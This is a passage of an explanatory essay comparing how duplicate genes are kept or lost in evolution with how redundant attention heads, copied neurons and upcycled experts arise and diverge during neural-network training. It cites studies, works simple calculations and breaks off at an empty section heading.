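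A second explanation is that losing a duplicate can upset the proportions of proteins that work together. Suppose a protein complex needs equal amounts of proteins A and B, and each gene makes 50 units. After the whole genome doubles, the cell makes 100 of each. If it then loses one copy of the gene for A, it makes 50 units of A and 100 of B, so half of the B has no partner. If this imbalance is harmful, selection acts against the loss. But if a small duplication copies only the gene for A, the duplication itself creates the imbalance, so selection acts against the new copy instead.

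This account, called dosage balance, therefore predicts opposite patterns after whole-genome and small duplications, and Birchler and Yang report that surveys have found them. Genes for transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) and for signalling proteins, which typically interact with many partners, often remain in two copies after the whole genome doubles but are unusually scarce among small duplications. Birchler and Yang consider this contrast strong evidence for dosage balance because other explanations do not predict it.

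Evidence from two other studies is mixed. *Evolutionary consequences of a large duplication event in Trypanosoma brucei* reports that after a large block of one chromosome was duplicated in this parasite, genes for surface proteins were especially likely to keep both copies. This would fit the theory if such proteins have few partners inside the cell. But balance alone does not predict the result of a comparison of 25 plant species described in *The road less travelled*, in which transcription factors tended to remain duplicated however the duplication arose.

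### Two weakened copies

Hypofunctionalization can preserve a pair of duplicate genes even if the organism never needed the extra product. In this process, mutations weaken both copies until neither makes enough product alone. Drift can spread these mutations as long as the two copies together still make enough.

The copies may weaken by different amounts. If a cell needs 60 units and the copies make 50 and 12, deleting the weaker one leaves 50, which is too little, and deleting the stronger one leaves only 12. Under this account, deleting either copy should therefore cause harm, though possibly much more for one than the other. Birchler and Yang add that requirements differ between tissues. A shortage in one critical tissue can keep both copies in the genome while their expression elsewhere changes freely.

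Birchler and Yang cite the *FLC* flowering genes in *Brassica*, the cabbage genus, as an example of expression drifting between copies. The genes' individual expression levels have diverged while their combined level has stayed the same. If such a shift went far enough, the weaker copy would become disposable again.

### When true redundancy is stable

None of these accounts explains a pair in which either copy alone is enough. Krakauer and Nowak review models of that case, several of which Nowak and others had published in 1997. In the basic model, each individual has one set of chromosomes and two copies of the gene, A and B. An individual is healthy if at least one copy works and dies if neither does. Mutation disables A at rate u_A and B at rate u_B.

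Suppose the population is large and mating reshuffles the copies every generation. Each death removes one disabled A and one disabled B, so deaths can remove disabled versions of both copies as fast as mutation creates them only if the mutation rates u_A and u_B are equal. If mutation disables B more often, broken versions of B accumulate until no working ones remain. Even with equal rates, nothing restores the balance after a chance disturbance, so drift eventually eliminates one copy.

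Redundancy can become stable if A also does the job slightly better. Let s be the loss of fitness in an individual that relies on B alone. Selection now removes disabled versions of A in two ways, through the deaths and through this small disadvantage, so A can withstand a higher mutation rate than B. Krakauer and Nowak give the condition that the less efficient copy must also have the lower mutation rate. For small s, the model just described settles at approximately

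frequency of disabled A = (u_A − u_B)/s

frequency of disabled B = s × u_B/(u_A − u_B).

If u_A is two in a million, u_B is one in a million and s is one in 10,000, about 1% of individuals carry a broken A and 0.01% a broken B. Selection keeps B because it rescues the 1%, so A fails regularly enough to answer Birchler and Yang's objection. Krakauer and Nowak suggest that a pair might come to meet the condition if the duplicate lands in a part of the chromosome where it is less active. This would make it less useful and, if active genes mutate more, also less prone to damage.

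Failures that are not inherited can have the same effect. An intact gene may still fail in some individuals because of an error during development. Let d_A and d_B be the probabilities of such failures in A and B. Krakauer and Nowak report that both copies can persist if u_A < d_B and u_B < d_A. Even if the copies are identical, B is useful in the fraction d_A of individuals in which A fails. This benefit has to outweigh u_B, the rate at which mutation destroys B.

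The same reasoning extends to n identical copies. Each copy matters only when the other n − 1 have all failed, so selection can preserve all n if dⁿ⁻¹ > u. If development fails in one individual in 50 (d) and the mutation rate is one in a million (u), selection could preserve four copies but not a fifth. Seoane's model includes the same kind of random failure, but it also counts the resources needed to run each copy.

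### Shared functions tied to unique ones

In the remaining explanation, the overlap can persist even if it isn't useful. Krakauer and Nowak describe two genes, A and B, that each have their own function. B can also perform A's function, but less well. The overlap is stable if mutations remove this second function from B less often than they disable A. In the extreme case, no mutation can remove the shared function without also destroying B's own. Selection for B's own function then preserves the shared one too, which is why biologists call this a piggyback mechanism.

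*Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) develops a similar idea called entanglement. Functions are entangled when they depend on the same parts of a gene. For example, a gene might have ten positions and three functions. Function X needs positions 1 to 6, function Y needs 5 to 10, and function S needs only 5 and 6. Damage to a position removes every function that depends on it.

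1. After duplication, a mutation at position 2 removes X from the first copy. Selection must now preserve X in the second.
2. A mutation at position 9 removes Y from the second copy. Selection must now preserve Y in the first.
3. Both copies still perform S. Damage at position 5 or 6 would remove S from one of them, but it would also remove the only remaining Y or the only remaining X.

Both copies therefore keep S indefinitely, although having it twice brings no advantage.

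Too much entanglement has the opposite effect. In the example, the first damaging mutation misses the shared positions with probability 8/10. For both copies to survive, the next mutation that matters must hit one of the four positions the intact copy can spare, rather than one of the six the damaged copy still needs. The chance of this is 4/10, so the pair survives in 32% of cases. If the shared stretch covers six positions instead of two, the figure drops to 8%. With no shared stretch it is 50%, but then no overlap remains between the copies. This calculation follows the duplication-degeneration-complementation model, with the shared stretch in place of the coding region.

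Kuzmin and colleagues simulated this process with randomly generated genes. They discarded any lineage in which both copies had lost the same original function, and continued until neither copy could tolerate another mutation. Many pairs lost a copy, especially the most entangled ones. Pairs with easily separable functions tended to divide them, while pairs with intermediate entanglement often divided some functions and shared others. The simulation included only harmful mutations, so it cannot show whether a useful one might eventually separate the entangled functions.

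### Triple deletions in yeast

Kuzmin and colleagues studied baker's yeast to find out how much overlap real pairs have kept. Yeast still has 551 duplicate pairs from the doubling of its genome, and they selected 240 for which it can survive without either copy. For each pair, they deleted each copy alone in two strains and both copies in a third. They then crossed these strains with about 1,200 others, each with a different third gene deleted or, if the gene was essential, weakened. They used colony size to measure how well each combination grew.

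Deleting the third gene helps reveal what the pair does. Suppose that strains lacking A, B or both grow normally, and that a strain lacking gene C grows at 0.9 of the normal rate. A strain lacking all three should also grow at 0.9. If it grows at only 0.5, while the strains lacking A and C or B and C still grow at 0.9, either copy was enough to limit the damage from losing C. This is a trigenic interaction, a sign that the functions of A and B overlap. If the strain lacking A and C already grows at 0.5, A has a function that B cannot take over. Kuzmin and colleagues call this a digenic interaction.

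Their measure of overlap is the trigenic interaction fraction,

F = T/(T + D),

where T is the number of harmful trigenic interactions and D the number of harmful digenic ones. The little-known genes ECM13 and YJR115W had 40 trigenic and 12 digenic interactions, so F is 40/52, or 0.77. At the other end are pairs like SKI7 and HBS1. Both of their proteins recognise ribosomes that have stalled while reading a gene's message, but they respond to different kinds of stall.

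Kuzmin and colleagues scored only the 161 of 240 pairs that had at least six interactions. The scores formed two clusters. F was above 0.4 in 47 pairs (29%), indicating substantial overlap, and below 0.4 in the other 114. The 79 unscored pairs tended to belong to larger gene families, in which other relatives may compensate even when both copies are missing.

The 29% is not an estimate for all surviving duplicates, because the selection left out pairs whose joint deletion kills the yeast, and these include some of the most redundant pairs. The count also depends on the formula for the expected growth of a triple deletion. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalysed the data with a different formula and found a network of functionally redundant genes that was almost 25% larger. The results also may not apply to genes that duplicated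 singly. Kuzmin and colleagues expect their model to cover these genes, but *The Roles of Whole-Genome and Small-Scale Duplications in the Functional Specialization* cites earlier evidence that yeast genes from the whole-genome duplication are more redundant than those from small duplications.

Laboratory growth tests can also miss a copy's separate function. Kuzmin and colleagues identified 63 pairs in which one copy had far fewer digenic interactions than the other. In 22 of them, the copy with fewer interactions was more active or necessary under special conditions, such as starvation or spore formation.

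The need for more product does not seem to explain the overlap by itself, since likely examples of it occurred among both high-scoring and low-scoring pairs. To look for entanglement, Kuzmin and colleagues compared how quickly corresponding positions in the two proteins had evolved. Pairs with high scores were more likely to share the same slow-changing and fast-changing positions, as expected if the same structural constraints apply to both copies. MRS3 and MRS4, which carry iron into mitochondria, are 76% identical and have an F of about 0.85. SKI7 and HBS1 are only 26% identical, and SKI7 has lost whole sections of the original gene.

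This evidence is suggestive at best, because two proteins that do the same job should have similar constraints whether or not that job is tied to a function unique to either protein. A direct test would have to show that mutations that remove the shared function from one copy also damage a function that only that copy performs.

### Lasting overlap and delayed loss

Dosage balance probably only delays loss. Hermansen, Hvidsten and colleagues (2016) explain in *Extracting functional trends from whole genome duplication events using comparative genomics* that one member of a balanced group eventually loses a copy by chance. Its partners are then in excess, so they are likely to lose their extra copies too unless they have changed function. Consistent with this, Birchler and Yang note that fewer pairs survive from older genome duplications. But the delay gives a pair more time to divide its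 functions or gain a new one. *Models for gene duplication when dosage balance works as a transition state* treats balance as this kind of delay.

Regulatory elements that both copies share can also prolong an overlap. Krakauer and Nowak explain that a small element is a small target for mutation, so it may survive in both copies for a long time, but mutation eventually silences it in one of them.

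Population size also affects how long redundancy lasts. Wagner (1997) finds in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection* that selection slows the decay of redundancy even in small populations, because parents with redundant genes have fewer defective offspring. According to Krakauer and Nowak, redundancy in his model can increase only if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is greater than one, so at a mutation rate of one in a million, the population must exceed a million.

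A need for more product can preserve both copies while it lasts, and hypofunctionalization can preserve them unless one copy recovers, but in both cases the organism needs both copies. Only three of the mechanisms can preserve a function indefinitely in two copies when either would be enough: a less efficient copy that also mutates less, frequent developmental failure, and entanglement. The first depends on a coincidence. Entanglement requires neither that coincidence nor frequent failures, so it is the most plausible general explanation for lasting overlap, though the yeast data do not prove it.

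Entanglement also does not require a population, so it could apply to attention heads if a backup head does other work and training cannot weaken its backup ability without harming that work.

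## How several heads come to do the same job

Attention heads that do the same job must learn it separately during training, since they are not copies of one another. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to the same sum, so training adjusts all of them in response to the same errors. If copying a token from earlier in the text would improve the model's predictions, gradient descent strengthens any head that already does this slightly, and several may end up doing it well.

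### Eight induction heads in a small model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no blocks of ordinary neurons, which could be trained on a laptop in about seven minutes. Each training example contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the images again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The model had to supply the matching label, here 0. The labels were random in every example, so the model could not memorize which label belonged to which character. It had to find the earlier image and copy the label that followed, which is what an induction head does.

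At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the example, and it was right half the time. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. Singh and colleagues measured each head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and head 3 showed it first and most strongly.

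Removing Head 3 from the trained model lowered accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads except Head 3, accuracy was again about 98%. The seven weaker heads together therefore did the task about as well as Head 3 alone, although individually they were less reliable. Head 2 alone scored 75% and Head 5 about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels.

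Measuring accuracy makes the heads look more redundant than they are. Accuracy can't rise much once the model gets nearly every answer right, but the loss keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition, so even the weak heads contributed.

The first layer had redundant heads too. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record at each position the token just before it, and the first layer had formed three of them. Each of the three, with the rest of its layer removed, was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, although removing them one at a time had suggested that only one mattered much.

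Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, so random failures during training cannot explain this redundancy. Such failures are the counterpart of the developmental failures that can preserve identical genes.

To find out what the extra heads were for, Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times, each time with only one second-layer head active throughout training. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than the full set. With Head 3 and any one other head active, the model learned nearly as fast as with all eight. The additional heads therefore mainly speed up learning.

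Head 3 also learned fastest on its own, as we would expect if the heads were competing to reduce the loss and the one with the best random start became the strongest. The rest of the order fits this explanation less well. Head 1 appeared second in the full model but was the third slowest to learn on its own. Across five random starts, however, heads that learned quickly on their own tended to become stronger.

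Singh and colleagues also considered, but did not settle, whether the later heads specialize in correcting Head 3's mistakes, which would be an early division of labour. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training examples. Head 5 scored 56% on those examples, lower than its 65% overall, which counts against the idea. But Head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, copied those two almost without error.

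### Induction heads in language models

These results come from a tiny model with a single artificial task. Later studies of language models also find overlapping induction heads, but they disagree about how many heads share the work. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one induction head had little effect on the detection of repeated patterns, but removing more than three effectively disabled it.

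*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified a group of thirty heads in GPT-2-small from the model's weights alone. Freezing their outputs at their average values removed 94.7% of a measure of copying from earlier text, compared with 60.8% for the model's five recognised induction heads and a median of 1.9% for random groups of thirty. Most of the thirty had almost no effect when removed individually. Some may supply information to the induction heads, as previous-token heads do, rather than duplicate them. But the small effect of each removal suggests that whatever these heads do, others do it too.

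The group of heads that share the job can also change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head at successive checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters and found that some strong induction heads later dropped out of this group. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in a model with 160 million parameters, some heads became better at induction as others became worse. It did not find this in a model with 14 million parameters.

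An informal post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, also tests Llama-3-8B on continuing a list of number pairs in which the second number is always twice the first plus three. Disabling every head in layers 10 and 11 did not significantly change the model's answer, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. The post gives no effect sizes, so it is weak evidence.

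These studies support the finding that several heads can share a job, but they do not show whether the extra heads speed up learning in large models, as they did in the small one.

### A late rise in retrieval heads

The number of heads that do a job may also increase long after the first ones have formed. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads, which fetch a fact from far back in a long text. Bayram hid a sentence containing a random passphrase in an extract from a book, then asked the model for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if, just before the answer, it attended most strongly to the passphrase in more than 10% of trials.

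Bayram applied this test to 45 checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with 1,024 heads. About 100 heads qualified during the first two trillion tokens of training. The number then rose steeply and stayed between 300 and 449, apart from one brief dip to 112. The genetic equivalent would be a few hundred unrelated genes taking up the same activity within a short time.

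A higher count does not show that the new heads were redundant. Showing that requires removal experiments, and Bayram ran his on finished models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which had 101 retrieval heads, he zeroed the components of the heads' queries and keys that track long distances. Doing this to the 30 strongest heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points relative to a control. At that rate, doing it to all 101 would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but accuracy fell by 97.5. We would expect this pattern from overlapping heads, although part of it may arise because the test counts only exact answers, so a weakened model can still score full marks.

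There is reason to be cautious about the rise itself. A single author observed it in one training run, using a detection method that agrees only partly with a stricter one. More seriously, Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the released version of OLMo-2-7B in his other tests, and he does not explain the discrepancy. Either later training removed most of the heads or the two sets of measurements are not comparable.

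### Two heads with one target

A small calculation can show why gradient descent lets several heads keep the same job. It is an illustration, much simpler than any real transformer. Two heads contribute amounts a and b to an output that should equal 1. Each contribution is the product of two weights, since a head's output depends on its value matrix multiplied by its output matrix. If the two weights within a head are equal, then a = w₁² and b = w₂². Training minimizes

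½(1 − a − b)² + ½λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where the second term stands in for weight decay, with λ = 0.1. In very small steps of gradient descent, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = w₁(1 − a − b − λ)

dw₂/dt = w₂(1 − a − b − λ).

The bracket is the same for both heads, so at any moment both grow at the same percentage rate. If a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01, a stays twice as large as b. Growth stops when the bracket reaches zero, at a + b = 0.9, so the heads end at 0.6 and 0.3.

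Neither head displaces the other because both grow while the error is still large. At the end an error of 0.1 remains, and its upward push on each weight exactly offsets the decay. Two heads also learn faster than one, with their total reaching half its final value about 11% sooner than the stronger head would alone and 25% sooner than the weaker one would. This fits the slower learning that Singh and colleagues saw in single heads.

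If each head is instead a single weight, the error pushes both heads up by the same amount rather than the same percentage, while decay shrinks the larger one more. The gap between them closes, and both settle at 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

Drift can eliminate a spare gene because damage to it does not lower fitness. In the calculation, however, damage to either head increases the error, which makes both heads grow. If damage cuts b from 0.3 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.8 and then recovers to 0.9, leaving b at 0.225 and the other head at 0.675.

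Training has restored the total but not the original split, much as the *FLC* genes in *Brassica* have kept only their combined expression level. But a redundant head is less likely than a spare gene to end up contributing nothing, because a language model can nearly always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident in the right answers, while a cell can get all the product it needs without the spare gene.

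### When one head displaces the other

The calculation assumes that each head depends on exactly two weights, but an induction head probably depends on more. Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation during training and identified three parts that have to develop together: the previous-token heads, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) described a simplified transformer with 19 parameters, three of which together formed the induction head. Training only those three gave almost the same course of learning as training all 19.

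Repeating the calculation with different numbers of equal weights in each head gives these final contributions, again from starts of 0.02 and 0.01.

| Weights multiplied in each head | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.48 and 0.48 |
| Two | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.60 and 0.30 |
| Three | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.90 and 0 |

With three weights, the head that starts ahead grows by a larger percentage, so its lead widens. Without weight decay, the weaker head keeps a small share because learning stops once the error is gone. With decay, the remaining error is too small to maintain the weaker head, which gradually disappears. In this case the heads do behave like duplicate genes, where one is lost because the other does the job.

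Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings, and their model ended with one strong head and several weaker ones, much like the case of three weights without decay. The resemblance is only suggestive, because several induction heads can share the same previous-token head, which makes it unclear how many factors belong to each head separately. They also trained the model with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, so the growth rates in the calculation do not carry over directly.

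The calculation makes other simplifications that could change the outcome. In it, the heads have only one job, so neither can specialize in something else, and both push the output in the same direction. It also omits the noise from training on random samples of text.

### What weight decay removes

In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied how weight decay affects pairs of matrices that a network multiplies together. Each attention head has two such pairs, the query and key matrices and the value and output matrices. A matrix acts along separate directions, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that penalizing the squared weights of both matrices in a pair becomes equivalent, during training, to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product. This tends to eliminate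 the product's weakest directions, which lowers its rank, the number of directions it uses.

In the simplest network they studied, a direction whose strength would be s if it best fit the data settles at s − λ if s is greater than λ, and disappears otherwise. (The total of 0.9 in the two-weight example is s − λ with s equal to 1.) With a single matrix in place of the two, every direction shrinks to s/(1 + λ) and none disappears. The analysis also supports treating the two weights in a head as equal, because weight decay quickly balances the two matrices.

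By this account, weight decay removes weak functions rather than spare copies. With λ at 0.1, a job worth 0.08 disappears from every head, while a job worth 1 survives even if several heads share it. In the two-weight example, a contribution of size a carries a penalty of λa, so one head that contributes 0.9 incurs the same penalty as two heads that contribute 0.6 and 0.3.

In language models with 125 million parameters, Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the attention matrices. The effect was already noticeable at 0.1, the value used to train GPT-3 and LLaMA. A moderate reduction in rank may help the model. With decay elsewhere in the network fixed at 0.1, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay in the attention layers, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

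*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a weaker effect in OLMo-2-1B, where the attention matrices stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay and only stronger decay reduced their rank much. Both studies measured how many directions heads use. This doesn't show how many heads still work, because a head can lose several directions and keep doing its job along the others.

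### How gradient noise can remove or merge units

Each step of training uses a small random sample of the data, so the gradient is partly noise. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this noise can drive a neuron's weights to zero even when the average gradient would make them grow. When the weights are close to zero, the noise is proportional to their size. Once all the weights into and out of a typical neuron are zero, their gradients are too, so the neuron stays inactive.

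Noise proportional to a weight's size tends to shrink the weight. Suppose that each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Over many steps, a typical weight shrinks towards zero because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, even though the average multiplier is 1.05. In the simplest case that Chen and colleagues analysed, a weight with average growth rate μ and noise of strength ζ collapses if μ is less than ζ²/2. A higher learning rate amplifies the noise, so the model may never learn weak patterns in the data.

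This is the closest counterpart so far to the loss of a gene by drift, since chance can remove a useful unit and the loss is hard to reverse. However, a neuron collapses only if the noise is strong enough to outweigh its usefulness, whereas even weak drift can eliminate a spare gene, given enough time.

The two-weight example may be more vulnerable to something like drift than this condition suggests. The error keeps the total near 0.9, but nothing restores the split between the heads. If noise affected the heads independently, the split would wander, and one head could eventually come close to zero while the other grew to make up the difference. Noise that changed both by the same percentage would not change the split. Heads that respond to the same errors in the same text are probably subject to both kinds of noise, so it is hard to say how fast a real pair would drift.

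Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted the independent neurons in each layer, excluding those with very small weights and counting nearly identical ones as one. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, and so did longer training at a high rate. Changing the batch size, which also alters the noise, had less consistent effects. Chen and colleagues expected much of their theory to apply to transformers but did not test it on them, so it is uncertain how often attention heads collapse this way.

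The nearly identical neurons are a second form of collapse, in which noise draws two different units together until their weights match. Duplicate genes, by contrast, start as copies. Once the two neurons' weights are exactly equal, they receive the same updates and stay equal. Deliberately copied units start in this condition.

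## What happens when parts of a network are copied

Engineers sometimes enlarge a trained network by copying parts of it, which can take less compute than training a bigger one from scratch. The copied parts share an origin as well as a function, so they are more like duplicate genes than ordinary attention heads are. But training alone may be unable to make exact copies differ from each other, a problem duplicate genes do not have.

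### Copying a neuron without changing the network

The best-known method, Net2Net, dates from 2015. Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *LEMON*, describe how it widens a layer. Take a neuron that reads an input x through incoming weights w, computes σ(w·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight v. Net2Net adds a second neuron with the same incoming weights and gives each of the two half of the outgoing weight. Since

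½v σ(w·x) + ½v σ(w·x) = v σ(w·x),

the next layer receives exactly what it received before. If the neuron's value is 5 and its outgoing weight is 0.8, the original contributed 4, and each copy now contributes 2.

A newly duplicated gene usually increases the amount of product in a cell. Halving the outgoing weights of a copied neuron and its original avoids a similar increase in the network, but it leaves the two neurons in a state much like hypofunctionalization, since removing either one reduces their combined contribution from 4 to 2.

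### The symmetry lock

To see why the copies stay identical, give them separate weights and write their joint output as

y = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x).

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with y. The gradients for the first copy are

∂L/∂w₁ = g v₁ σ′(w₁·x) x

∂L/∂v₁ = g σ(w₁·x),

and those for the second copy have the same form. Both contain the same g, because the copies add to the same output. If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, the gradients are equal, so a training step changes both copies by the same amount. They are therefore still equal at the next step, when the same argument applies, and so on until training ends.

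Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, call this state a symmetry lock. The network has more weights, but a locked pair can do only what a single neuron with outgoing weight v₁ + v₂ could. Weight decay does not break the lock, because it shrinks both copies by the same factor. The noise from training on random samples of text does not break it either, because both copies process the same samples. Yu and colleagues also show that the lock survives under Muon, an optimizer designed to make the updates within a weight matrix less alike.

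The lock requires an exact match, so any difference between the copies breaks it, but the difference may not last. In the two-head calculation from the previous section, one head's lead could shrink, persist or grow until the other head disappeared, depending on how many weights each head multiplied. Both copies can remain useful in different ways only if there is more than one task to perform.

### Unequal outgoing weights

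Wang and colleagues make the copies train differently without changing what the network computes. They split the original neuron's outgoing weights v into αv and βv, where α and β are unequal but add up to 1. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient for each copy's incoming weights is the original gradient multiplied by that copy's share, α or β. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the original gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the incoming weights change by 0.07 in one copy and 0.03 in the other. From then on, the two neurons respond differently to the same input.

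The method also works for whole attention heads. Wang and colleagues copy a head's query, key and value matrices and split its output matrix unequally. At first, both heads attend to the same tokens and add vectors to the residual stream that point in the same direction but differ in length. The gradient reaches the other three matrices through the output matrix, so they start to change at different rates in the two heads. One diagram in the paper shows a layer growing from two heads to three by copying only the first.

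Wang and colleagues also use copies to insert a new layer. In one version, the copies in a pair have outgoing weights of αv and −αv. Their contributions cancel, so the new layer initially has no effect on the network. The two copies receive gradients in opposite directions, so they separate immediately.

Unequal positive shares may separate the copies more slowly in practice than these gradients suggest. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so gradients of 0.7 and 0.3 produce almost the same first step. The copies begin to separate only once their outgoing weights have changed enough that one gradient is no longer a fixed multiple of the other.

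Wang and colleagues report that their full method, which also lowers the learning rate faster, reduced the computation needed for training by 56.7% for vision transformers and 33.2% for the language model BERT, compared with training from scratch. These savings show that the enlarged models learn efficiently, but not whether the copied heads come to perform different functions.

### Noise and dropout

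Adding random noise to the copied weights also lets the copies diverge. Net2Net does this, but Wang and colleagues object that the enlarged network then no longer matches the original and performs worse at first.

That initial damage may not matter much. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) enlarged small GPT-2-style models in several ways and compared how fast the larger models learned. Copying with noise worked better than copying alone, and shrinking the inherited weights first helped further. Without noise, copying was no better than filling the new positions with zeros. This is understandable, since a blank neuron is stuck just as an exact copy is, though for a different reason. If its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, it typically receives no gradient, as in the collapse that Chen and colleagues described.

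The most reliable method in these tests copied no units. Mallik and colleagues shrank the inherited weights to 40% of their size, filled the new positions with zeros and added noise everywhere. The resulting models consistently outperformed models grown with Net2Net at sizes of up to 610 million parameters, although Net2Net preserves the original function much better. In their experiments, the freedom to learn something new mattered more than inheriting the original function exactly.

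Dropout should also make identical copies diverge, provided that it switches off each copy independently. When only one copy is on, it alone receives a gradient. With a dropout rate of 10%, this happens to a given pair 18% of the time, so the copies would differ almost from the start. But dropout could still favour overlap in what the two copies do, because it is the kind of random failure that makes a second copy worth keeping in Seoane's model.

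### Widening a language model halfway through training

Yu and colleagues tested these ideas on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. In such a model, a layer has many separate blocks of ordinary neurons (the experts), and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Their version had 2.5 billion parameters, with about 0.5 billion active for each token. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, doubled its width, and trained it on another 100 billion.

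The researchers doubled the number of neurons in each expert (from 512 to 1,024), the length of the residual stream vectors (from 1,024 to 2,048), or both. They kept the number and size of the attention heads the same, so the experiment tests copied neurons and channels (single positions in the residual stream vectors), and its results may not carry over to copied heads.

Yu and colleagues first compared five ways to fill in the experts' new weights, using combinations of copies, random numbers and zeros. They rescaled the weights so that signals in the network kept their typical size. Copying both the incoming and the outgoing weights preserved the network's function but gave clearly worse final results than the other combinations.

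Yu and colleagues then changed how the optimizer treated the copies. Adam bases each step partly on running averages of each weight's past gradients. Copying these averages along with the weights, or resetting them for all weights, treats the old and new halves alike. With either approach, the model recovered slowly and ended with a higher loss. Resetting the averages only for the new weights made the two halves change differently, and the model recovered faster and reached a lower loss. They also temporarily raised the learning rate for the new weights alone, to 1.3 times its current value. With both changes, copying went from the worst way to fill in the new weights to the best.

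These are the final losses. The original model, trained on all 200 billion tokens without being widened, reached 2.3673.

| What was doubled | Wide from the start | Plain copying | Full method | Computation saved by the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each expert | 2.3096 | 2.3276 | 2.3153 | 20% |
| Residual stream | 2.2795 | 2.3082 | 2.2933 | 25% |
| Both | 2.2225 | 2.2615 | 2.2415 | 35% |

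The savings are relative to training the wide model from the start on the same number of tokens. The full method ends with a slightly higher loss, as expected with less computation. It scores better on average across 12 downstream tests, but one arithmetic test accounts for more than half of the advantage in each of the three settings.

The results for plain copying are hard to explain if the copies stayed identical. The widened model could then have computed only what the original could, so its loss should have stayed near 2.3673. Instead, plain copying achieved 67% to 73% of the improvement from being wide from the start, compared with 84% to 90% for the full method. Copying also changes the effective size of the training steps, which could explain part of this gain. But it seems more likely that the copies did separate, though slowly or incompletely, perhaps because tiny numerical differences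 between them grew.

### Experts copied from a single block

Engineers copy whole blocks of neurons when they convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which is called upcycling. The standard method, from *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), copies a layer's block into every expert and adds a router with random weights. In *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026) duplicate experts in models that already have them, which is even closer to duplicating a gene in an existing genome.

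Two copied experts can diverge because the router sends them different tokens, which gives them different gradients. *Sparse Upcycling* concludes that they will start to do so. *Marco-MoE* (2026) argues instead that identical experts start with no difference between their gradients and struggle to specialize. The gradients are identical only if the experts process the same tokens with the same weighting. But a random router has not learned to send legal texts to one expert and medical texts to another, and if both receive a similar mixture, their gradients may be similar on average.

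Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, measured how far such copies diverge. They upcycled two language models of about eight billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, and trained them on legal and biomedical text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the total weight changes in the legal and biomedical experts. This is 100% if both experts changed in exactly the same direction and close to zero if the directions are unrelated.

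For plain copies, the similarity was 36.83% in Llama and 31.06% in Qwen. The copies had clearly separated, but they had also moved partly in the same direction. If each expert's change were the sum of a common part and an independent part of typical size, the common part would make up about a third of the change's squared length. Experts that started from separate random weights had similarities of only 0.03% and 0.01%.

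The random experts may have learned similar functions despite their low values, because two units that start from unrelated weights can learn the same function through unrelated changes. Attention heads do this when they become similar without copying. The comparison is more informative for copies, which start from the same weights. But it measures only the direction of change, so copies that have moved a short distance in different directions may still compute nearly the same function.

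The plain copies had come to differ, but the router's behaviour suggests that they had not divided the work by subject. Cao and colleagues checked how often the router's selection included the expert intended for a text's domain. For plain copies in Llama, this figure went from 69.3% before training to 69.6% afterwards for legal text, and from 63.0% to 63.6% for biomedical text. Picking two of the three experts at random would include the intended one 67% of the time.

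Cao and colleagues separated the copies much more sharply by first training the router to recognise the domains, then updating each copy only on text from its own domain. The similarity fell to 0.59% in Llama and 0.76% in Qwen, although the copies had started from identical weights. This separation also appears to be useful. When the researchers updated both copies on both domains and kept the rest of the method the same, average performance fell in all six comparisons, across two models and three kinds of text. The largest drop was in Llama's biomedical score, from 68.4 to 62.3.

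### When separating copies helps

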